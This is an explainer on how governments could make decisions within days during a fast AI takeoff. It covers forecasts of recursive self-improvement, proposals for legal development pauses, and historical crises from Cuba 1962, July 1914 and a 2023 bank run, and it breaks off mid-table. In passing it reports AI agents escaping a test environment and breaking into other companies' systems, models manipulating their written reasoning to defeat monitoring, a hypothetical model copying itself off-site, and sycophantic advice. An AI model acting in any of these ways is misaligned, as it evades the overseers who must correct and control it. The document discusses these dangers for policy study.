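# AI Advice for Governments That Must Decide Within Days During a Fast AI Takeoff

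## What a fast AI takeoff is and what it would ask of governments

A fast AI takeoff is a hypothetical scenario in which AI goes from roughly matching people at intellectual work to far surpassing them within months or less. In most accounts, it begins inside AI companies. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can have them develop their own successors, and each generation then helps build the next one faster. A period in which AI does most AI research like this is called an intelligence explosion. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and soon surpass human intelligence. AI companies now mostly use the term recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes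 the Claude models, defines this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy.

During a fast takeoff, governments might have to decide whether to order a company to stop training a model, how to answer a rival state that seems to be pulling ahead, or what to do about a weapon nobody had planned for. Some of these choices would be hard to reverse, and some could come with deadlines of days or weeks. AI might also help officials keep up. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can already search, summarise and draft. AI decision support is AI that gathers facts, forecasts, drafts options or recommends a course of action while a person formally decides, though that person can sign an order without having weighed it.

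### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the best-known argument that governments would struggle to keep pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive roughly a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while the people and institutions that have to respond work at about the same speed as before.

Their case starts from the supply of research labour. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that in early 2025 the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends let the number of AI "workers" of a given ability grow about 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI contributes only a small share of it. Once AI's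 contribution roughly matches that of all human researchers, total effort begins to grow at close to the AI rate.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because each advance in a field tends to take more work than the last and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that to make a century's progress in a decade, research effort would have to reach about 600 times today's level by the decade's end. They raise the requirement to 10,000 times because some research has to wait for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger and AI does not speed up work on its own software, but research effort still increases about ten million times over the decade after AI matches human researchers.

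On those figures, the argument has a margin for error of about a thousandfold. It is weaker in assuming that AI can stand in for researchers across most fields. If progress in medicine depends on trials in human patients, a million more virtual biologists may change little. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the argument depends on the average across fields, and that mathematics, computer science and simulation could keep that average high. That seems right for total progress, but it also means that progress would speed up unevenly, and a government would notice it first in fields where ideas quickly become software.

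If technological change speeds up, the time available for a decision shrinks by the same factor, provided the events that set the deadline speed up too. An institution that can't respond any faster will have proportionally more change to deal with by the time it acts. With a tenfold speedup, the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would become about 31 hours. A law that takes two years to pass would arrive after the equivalent of twenty years of change at the ordinary pace, and a four-year term of office would span the equivalent of forty.

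Even short procedural delays matter more when technology changes faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States. A key meeting of the drug regulator's advisers came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If change came ten times faster, 150 days' worth of change at the old pace would happen during that notice period alone. They also describe the same speedup another way, with technology advancing at the pace of the past century but everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

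The claim that windows will shrink is more doubtful than the claim that delays will lengthen. Faster research does not make a ship cross the Atlantic sooner, so windows that depend on ships, elections or construction will stay about as long as they were. A tenfold speedup alone would also not require decisions within days. It would cut a one-year policy process to about five weeks, and cutting it to one week would take a speedup of about fifty times. Deadlines of days would therefore require either a burst much faster than the average pace of a compressed century, such as a fast takeoff in AI itself, or a particular event that forces a choice.

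### When a deadline becomes a crisis

In ordinary speech almost any urgent problem is a crisis. The political scientist Charles Hermann, in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), complained about this looseness and proposed three conditions. A crisis threatens goals to which the decision-makers give high priority, it leaves them little time before the situation changes and the decision with it, and it takes them by surprise. He thought governments would decide quite differently when only one or two of the conditions held. For serious threats, that gives four kinds of situation:

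| Time to respond | Surprise? | Hermann's term | How he expected governments to decide | An example he gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | Crisis | A few top officials choose, setting aside normal procedure | The attack on South Korea, 1950 |
| Short | No | Reflexive | Officials carry out an existing plan with small changes | The Berlin blockade, 1948 |
| Long | Yes | Innovative | Officials search widely and give new ideas a hearing | Britain's notice that it would end aid to Greece, 1947 |
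| Long | No | Deliberative | Many agencies bargain over rival proposals | The American debate on rearmament, 1950 |

Hermann illustrated these hypotheses with examples from American foreign policy but did not test them in that essay. One was that leaders in a crisis would have little new information, because nobody had gathered it beforehand, and would fall back on incomplete analogies with earlier events and on their existing opinions of whoever had caused the crisis. An AI adviser that can assemble the facts in minutes would be most useful in such a situation. It would also be most influential, because leaders would have little else to weigh against its advice.

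On Hermann's account, a takeoff could still surprise governments even though AI companies have loudly warned of one. He defined surprise by what the decision-makers themselves perceive, and judged how surprising a situation was by whether contingency plans existed and whether similar events had happened before. A takeoff has no precedent. A government that has read the warnings but made no plans will probably experience a specific event, such as a stolen model or a rival's sudden lead, as a crisis. A government with a plan is in the reflexive situation, where it can act faster but has little chance to consider whether the plan fits.

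### Why governments could not simply wait for better AI

A natural objection to preparing for any of this is that the only thing to work on now is alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers and users intend. On this view, if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is misaligned, it may take over and the other decisions will not matter. If it is aligned, governments can ask it to solve the remaining problems.

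MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for drug candidates that AI will soon find in bulk. But they reject it as a general rule, for several reasons.

Some challenges arrive before AI is good enough to help governments handle them. A group of people could use moderately capable AI to seize a government or an AI company, and whoever held power afterwards would also control the more capable AI that came later. Nobody else could then use that AI to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would probably arrive before that of AI itself taking over, because a takeover is easier when powerful people are helping. AI could also damage public reasoning before it is good enough to help manage the damage.

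The chance to deal with other problems may close well before the problems arrive. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may shape how many drones they build later. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much. Officials also need time to learn enough to follow events. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to sign. Before then, two rival states might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that follow superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it, and so agree to share.

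Early choices also affect what help governments can get from AI. Rules on procurement and data privacy could keep officials from using advanced AI at a key moment, and decisions made now about how AI systems should behave could shape the advice that later leaders get. Even leaving a decision to AI therefore depends on earlier human decisions about which AI is used, for whom, and with what instructions.

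The argument from early challenges matters most for decisions with a deadline of days, because a government must act before the adviser it would like to have exists. The argument from time lags is that some things cannot be done in days, with or without AI, so a government that has not already started on them will not have the option. The bargain between rivals is the most speculative, because it needs promises that both sides believe, and MacAskill and Moorhouse call credible commitments of this kind very challenging. They also suggest that governments can sometimes postpone a challenge until better AI arrives, for instance by agreeing that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now. Governments would have to make the decision to postpone early.

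### The position in December 2026

By late 2026 AI was doing much of the work of building AI, though people still chose most of the goals. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to Anthropic's codebase, and the length of task that models could reliably finish alone was doubling about every four months. OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and the model had already helped solve some long-open problems in the field. In June Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived. By September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*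 that it had started across the industry, and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, strongly expected that the pace could be sustained into recursive self-improvement, and worried that no one was prepared. Amodei then proposed legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Anthropic adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days before a new frontier model works on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed this wait as wholly inadequate.

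### Deciding too late, or ceasing to decide

A government in a fast takeoff could fail in two opposite ways. If it doesn't use AI, its officials read, consult and draft at their usual speed while the situation changes, so they decide either late or with incomplete information. If it relies on AI, it gets a briefing within the hour with options that look well argued, and its leaders may approve what the system recommends because nobody has had time to form another view. If this happens often enough, it becomes wholesale deference, the habit of accepting an adviser's recommendations without judging each one. The leaders still sign the orders, but the AI is in effect making the decisions.

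Some government slowness is useful, and AI should not remove all of it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that AI can go from a toy to something world-changing in the years that the United States Congress may take to act, but he also grants that governments have grave powers that they usually should not use hastily. Part of the delay comes from queues and notice periods, but part of it gives opponents time to find the flaw in a plan, and a faster process could remove both.

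People discussing AI advice often mix up three questions that need different evidence: whether the advice is accurate, whether leaders can check it, and whether following it is legitimate. Suppose an AI system tells a head of government that a company's newest model has begun copying itself to computers outside its data centre, and recommends cutting power to the site within twelve hours.

Accurate advice would be right about whether the model really is escaping and whether cutting the power would stop it. A good record on other questions helps here, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that trust earned on forecasts people can later verify might carry over to matters they cannot. It might, but a record is least informative about an event without precedent. Accuracy also depends on the system's character. In Wiblin's interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (2025),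 MacAskill compares a president surrounded by yes-men with one whose expert advisers are willing to push back. The AI equivalent of a yes-man is a sycophantic model, which tends to tell users what they already believe or want to hear.

A head of government may receive accurate advice and have no way to verify it. Twelve hours may be too short to send anyone to the site, and a second AI system may disagree with the first. One possible check is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. OpenAI has used this method to look for misaligned aims in its own models, but Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He was writing about safety research, but a cabinet office trying to learn why a system recommended cutting the power would face the same difficulty, with less expertise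 and a deadline.

Legitimacy depends on who has the right to decide, so better models would not settle it, even if their advice were correct and someone had confirmed it. The head of government may have no legal power to shut down a private data centre, or may need the legislature's consent. Citizens can remove a leader who decides badly, but they have no such power over an adviser whose recommendations the leader merely passes on. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that if only a small group has access to the most capable systems, it may become difficult for anyone else to hold that group to account.

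## Where the deadlines would come from and which ones can be moved

The twelve-hour limit in that example came from the AI system, so the head of government would have to judge the deadline as well as the advice. In a takeoff, time pressure could also come from the speed of AI progress, a rival's small lead, an ongoing attack or accident, public panic, or a company's chosen release date for a model. A deadline is movable if it depends on a person or organisation that could wait, or that somebody else could persuade or compel to wait, and fixed if it depends on an event that nobody involved can postpone, such as malware spreading through hospital networks.

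### How quickly AI progress could force decisions

AI progress would create deadlines that no one announces. Each time a company finishes a stronger model, it can use that model to help develop the next one, and a government that wants a say in this has to act before the company starts. If a takeoff lasted a year and went through six generations of models, one of these deadlines would pass every two months on average. A government that missed one would face the same decision again about a more capable model.

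The main argument for a takeoff that fast relies on software improvements alone. Suppose a company gets no new chips while its AI systems do the research that makes AI software more efficient. Better software gives the company more and better AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. If the first doubling of efficiency takes three months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take about 13 months. If each later doubling takes 20% longer instead, ten take about six and a half years.

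Researchers call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion or a software-only singularity. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has built a toy model of it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model gives superintelligence in about a year if a software-only singularity happens. Much of the disagreement is about whether it will happen.

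The *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the path from full automation of coding to superintelligence. Lifland and his co-authors work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for AI 2027, a scenario that fits the whole takeoff into that year. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 38% chance that better research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, would be enough by itself for runaway acceleration. His middle simulation took five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence. He and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thought the real takeoff would be faster. Lifland's own median estimate was two years, and Kokotajlo's was one and a half.

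The group has changed its dates repeatedly. The 2025 model put automated coding three to five years later than the forecast behind AI 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly earlier dates.

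The largest change came in November, after METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by then had been less than 4%. All the forecasters in the group now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods gave dates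 from February 2027 to mid-2028.

There are good reasons to expect a slower takeoff. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas a lot of research involves deciding which questions are worth asking. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Nine months earlier, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had criticised the AI Futures Model because changing one uncertain input could move its forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected growth in training compute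 and research staff to slow.

However, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Other forecasts still differ widely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

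There is strong evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but the claim that this will continue through a whole takeoff is an extrapolation. One group of forecasters moved its dates by years, in both directions, within twelve months, so a government can't plan around a single date. Even a takeoff as fast as the one in AI 2027 lasts for months, so AI progress alone would mostly set deadlines of weeks or longer.

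### Rivals, attacks, panic and release dates

A deadline set by a rival's small lead depends on an estimate of what the rival is doing. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a government stops one company, a competitor may pass it, and if the government stops them all, another country may catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing no matter what the others do, though all might prefer to slow down together. The deadline can be moved if each side can verify that the other has stopped.

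Losing a lead may also matter less than it seems, because a government gains little by rushing to protect a lead that a rival could erase through theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

In an attack or accident, the deadline depends on what the attacker or malfunctioning system does, and the harm from waiting can grow every hour. This is the clearest case for acting within days, though often only a first step is needed that soon. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into other companies' systems, OpenAI paused its own model training, as Axios reported. A pause like that leaves time to work out what to do next.

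Some discoveries can be mistaken for attacks already under way. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Cryptographers formed an emergency review group, but the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. The deadline here is the day somebody makes the attack practical, and no one knows when that will be.

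News of such a discovery could still cause public panic. Journalists and voters would demand a response the same afternoon, and leaders who waited would look as if they had lost control. In most cases, a government can meet that deadline by explaining what it knows and when it will decide. But panic can itself do damage. If people heard that bank encryption had failed and rushed to withdraw their money, the government would have only hours to act, even if the news was wrong.

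Developers set their own release dates and can change them, though they lose some revenue and market position by doing so. Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident had forced the delay. The release date may also come too late to matter for governments, because a company can use a model internally well before selling it. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released.

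### Buying time instead of deciding faster

A government that needs more than a week to decide well can try to get more time. Amodei's November 2026 proposal would do this by law. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered even small improvements, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is probably longer because each new generation of AI would be built with help from older models. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

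Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up throughout a takeoff. Häggström supposes that self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay in training has even less effect, two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. Delays help most when they hold up the step that drives the acceleration.

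Besides slowing the takeoff overall, a waiting period would give a government a known interval between when a stronger model exists and when it starts building its successor. Officials who might otherwise have had a week would have two or three months to test the model, consult and object. The rule would not stop someone from stealing the model during the wait, or the company from using it for other work.

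In July 2026, the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the effort. The blogger Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without such groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means. This seems right at least for verifying a slowdown, because rivals would have to trust the verification before they relied on it.

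In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits based on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of on calendar dates. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

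If a government misses a deadline at present, the company goes ahead, but under a binding capability limit the company would have to wait for a decision. Downes (2026), in a short commentary named after the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The time pressure could also return at each threshold, because a company losing money every week would press for quick approval. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, and prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

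Another proposal is for the United States to commit in advance to a one-month pause in frontier AI development. The pause would start when a panel of experts, guided by technical and economic benchmarks, declared that an intelligence explosion was about to begin. During the pause, a convention would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. By then, delegates would have better AI to help them deliberate and a clearer view of what was coming, and agreeing on a date beforehand would let officials prepare.

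A month is short for so many treaties, so the plan depends on doing most of the drafting earlier. It also assumes the leading country is more than a month ahead and the takeoff lasts for months or years. If the takeoff took only weeks, the delegates might arrive after the important events. The panel could also declare the explosion too early, or governments could wait for a declaration that never came while more gradual dangers built up.

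### Objections to buying time

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals could get ahead. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States can still slow down. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his answer as being that the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and seek an international deal. If China refused and seemed set on racing, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing the race. His group also favours a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

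Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. A government that only needs a month to make one decision does not have to settle this disagreement, because a lead of a few months is enough.

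Enforcement is harder. In September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but by early December there was no new law. Someone would have to check how a company uses a model internally, and Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. METR's experience suggests that this can work, but also that the public may have to take the evaluators' conclusions on trust. A company could also avoid the waiting period by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly" more capable. Lifland's estimate of the delay assumes that this loophole is closed.

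David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that do not suit the many small custom models businesses use. In September he had said the laboratories were free to slow down by themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he preferred product liability to an approval regime.

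The charge is stronger against mandatory audits and resident evaluators than against the waiting period. Audits and evaluators would be expensive for a new company trying to reach the frontier, while the waiting period would apply only to frontier models and so would not affect most small companies. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability but thinks it is not enough alone. His view is more convincing for the largest risks, because a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

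The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a pause would be more valuable close to a takeoff, when researchers would have more dangerous models to study and more capable AI to help study them. Amodei similarly thinks that slowing down to work on alignment in 2023, when there were calls for a pause, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that current models are advanced enough to make the extra time useful. If the November forecasts are right, a takeoff is close, and a government that waits for the best moment to pause could miss it. Shulman's argument is therefore a reason to prepare a pause now, even for those who would not start one yet.

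### A test for deadlines

Before accepting a deadline, officials can ask what will happen if they haven't decided by then, and who could postpone that consequence. If they can name nothing beyond embarrassment or a missed announcement, the deadline is self-imposed. If the consequence is more serious but someone could postpone it, officials can try to get more time before trying to decide faster.

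| Deadline | If nobody decides in time | Who could postpone it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware is spreading through hospital networks | More hospitals lose their records | Nobody, though disconnecting networks slows the damage | Fixed |
| A rival may take the lead in three months | The rival leads, if the estimate is right | The rival, under a deal both sides can verify | Movable by agreement |
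| A company will use a new model to build the next one from Monday | The next model arrives sooner and with less scrutiny | The company, or a government with the legal power | Movable |
| A company will release a model next week | Customers and attackers get access | The company, or a government with the legal power | Movable |
| A minister has promised a decision by the evening news | Journalists criticise the minister | The minister | Self-imposed |

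The test works less well for gradual dangers. Officials may not be able to identify the day a company stops understanding its own models, so if they wait for a definite event, they could wait too long. In these cases it makes sense to set a date in advance, even though the exact date is arbitrary.

If an AI system recommends cutting a data centre's power within twelve hours, officials should ask it what would happen if they waited longer. If it says that copies of the model at the site will have reached computers abroad, they can check whether unusual amounts of data are leaving the site. Disconnecting the site from outside networks might stop the copying and give them days to decide about the power. If the system gives no reason for the twelve hours, they should not treat it as a deadline.

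## What governments did in past crises with days to decide

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Intelligence specialists estimated that the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days, according to *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, by George, Hall and Simons. After that, an air attack might miss some of them, and their crews could launch those at American cities. President John F. Kennedy also had to act before the news leaked, which his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected within about a week. Kennedy took six days to decide. In that time most of his advisers went from favouring an air strike to supporting a naval blockade, so the crisis is the usual example of how valuable a few extra days can be.

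### Cuba: from an air strike to a blockade

Kennedy learned of the missiles early on Tuesday 16 October and met his advisers late that morning. The JFK Library's transcript shows how fast the options narrowed. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, began by outlining two broad courses: a sudden air strike, or several days of warnings to allies, to Cuba's leader Fidel Castro and to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Much of the discussion that followed was about how large the strike should be. McNamara wanted to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear stores along with the missiles, and expected perhaps two or three thousand Cuban casualties.

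Kennedy then listed the choices he saw. The United States could bomb the missile bases alone, bomb more widely, or do both and add a blockade. His brother Robert, the attorney general, added an invasion. Before the meeting ended, Kennedy said they were "certainly going to do number one", the strike on the missile bases. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked whether this ruled out a political approach, and another adviser promised to develop both the political and military approaches.

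On the morning of 16 October 1962, a blockade was considered only as a way to stop replacement missiles from arriving after the bombing, but by the evening it had become an alternative to bombing. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, outlined three courses of action in the 40 minutes before they returned to the White House. The middle course, between diplomacy and attack, included a blockade. Kennedy eventually adopted the idea, but it took most of a week to win support.

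The historian Mark White traced the argument day by day through the tapes and minutes. On Tuesday George Ball, Rusk's deputy, compared a surprise strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. On Wednesday Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued for a blockade, opposing Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who wanted military action. On Thursday Thompson argued that a blockade would open a period of negotiation, and Robert Kennedy told the president that Ball had a good point. By Friday Robert Kennedy was pressing the Pearl Harbor comparison himself. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) recounts that on Sunday the president questioned the general in charge of tactical air forces, who confirmed that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95% of the missiles. The president announced the blockade on Monday evening.

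The blockade then gave both governments more time. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second letter the next morning also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to answer only the first letter. Kennedy sent his brother to secretly promise the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would go too, and Khrushchev accepted on 28 October.

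Six days of discussion still left large gaps. George and colleagues point out that when Kennedy announced the blockade, his advisers had not worked out how it would remove the missiles already in Cuba. The sociologist David Gibson, whose work Morgan describes, analysed the recorded conversations. He argues that the group reached agreement partly by ceasing to discuss some risks, including the risk that if the blockade failed, the US would have to bomb missiles that were ready to fire. The group also did not know that the Soviet Union had sent about 100 nuclear warheads for short-range battlefield weapons, which American officials learned only in 1992.

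### What the Kennedys thought haste would have done

In a December 1962 broadcast, John Kennedy doubted that he would have "chosen as prudently as we finally did" in the Cuban missile crisis if he had had to act in the first 24 hours (American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962). He recalled that about 15 advisers had often changed their views over five or six days. Several members of Congress proposed a different course when he briefed them on the Monday, but he thought they would probably have agreed with him if they had gone through the same five days.

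In the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison writes that Robert Kennedy had no doubt his brother would have chosen an air strike followed by an invasion if he had needed to decide within the first 48 hours. Allison thinks the Soviet commander would almost certainly have responded with battlefield nuclear weapons. He quotes a note in which Robert Kennedy wrote "if we go in, we go in hard". But Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy library, argues in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that the note almost certainly dates from 27 October, so it is poor evidence about the first two days.

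Historians have broader reasons to distrust Robert Kennedy. His memoir, *Thirteen Days*, presents him as a steady supporter of the blockade. Morgan says the book was drafted to help his presidential campaign and then heavily edited by President Kennedy's speechwriter. On the tapes of the first day, Robert Kennedy argues for an invasion and wonders aloud about finding a pretext for one. The memoir says Rusk frequently missed meetings, but he attended 19 of the 20 that the president recorded. It also says the first five days were mainly about the morality of a surprise attack, which Stern calls completely untrue. The publisher's summary of Stern's *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* gives a similar warning about other advisers' memoirs.

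White and Stern disagree about how much Robert Kennedy changed his position. White finds him backing the blockade from the third day, with some wavering later, while Stern considers him a hawk throughout. John Kennedy also had a reason to describe his decision as careful. But the claim about the first day rests on the tape, which records that within hours the president chose a strike, and not on either brother's memory. It is less certain that he would have carried it out. McNamara said that morning that the air force could attack within hours if it had to, but that the military chiefs would prefer to wait some days, and Kennedy could have changed his mind in that time.

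More time also does not guarantee a better choice. In the same interview, Kennedy recalled that his advisers had given unanimous but wrong advice about the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which failed in April 1961 after officials had planned it for months.

### July 1914: fixed plans and short ultimatums

In 1914, European leaders had over a month between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the start of general war, but most of that time had passed before one side knew how serious the crisis was.

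| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 June | A Bosnian Serb nationalist kills the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary |
| 5–6 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary its support |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum and allows 48 hours for a reply |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the demands, and Austria-Hungary rejects the reply |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
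| 30 July | Russia orders its whole army to mobilise |
| 31 July | Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3–4 August | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium, and Britain enters the war |

Austria-Hungary chose the 48-hour deadline itself. Its officials had worded the demands so that Serbia would reject them, and they refused Russia's request for an extension. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, read Serbia's reply on 28 July 1914 and thought it removed the reason for war, but Austria-Hungary declared war the same day.

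Military plans then set deadlines that civilian leaders could hardly change. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready, so each day of Russian mobilisation made the plan less likely to work. Russia's generals told the tsar that calling up only the forces facing Austria-Hungary would disrupt any later full mobilisation. On 1 August, when Wilhelm briefly hoped to fight only Russia, his chief of staff answered that nobody could improvise a new deployment for the whole army.

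The political scientist Ole Holsti studied how the leaders behaved as the pressure rose, and *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986) summarises his findings. The number of messages grew enormously, but leaders often disregarded information that did not fit their expectations. They concentrated on immediate consequences. They also came to believe that they had few choices left while their opponents had many, and so felt less responsible for what followed. George adds that officials with little time to adapt a contingency plan are more likely to apply it mechanically, and that secrecy makes people outside the department that wrote the plan less likely to examine it first.

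Historians still argue about how much haste contributed to the war. Some leaders in Vienna and Berlin wanted a war with Serbia and accepted the risk of a larger one, and another week might not have changed their minds. There is better evidence that time pressure removed chances to avoid war in the last few days than that it caused the war.

### March 2023: a bank rescue in one weekend

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which held the money of many American technology companies, collapsed within three days. Officials again had measures prepared, and these worked much better.

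| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March | The bank announces a loss of $1.8 billion and says it needs new capital |
| Thursday 9 March | Customers withdraw $42 billion |
| Friday 10 March | California's regulator closes the bank and hands it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits |
| Sunday 12 March | New York closes Signature Bank, and federal officials promise that customers of both banks will have all their money the next day |
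| Monday 13 March | Customers can withdraw their money |

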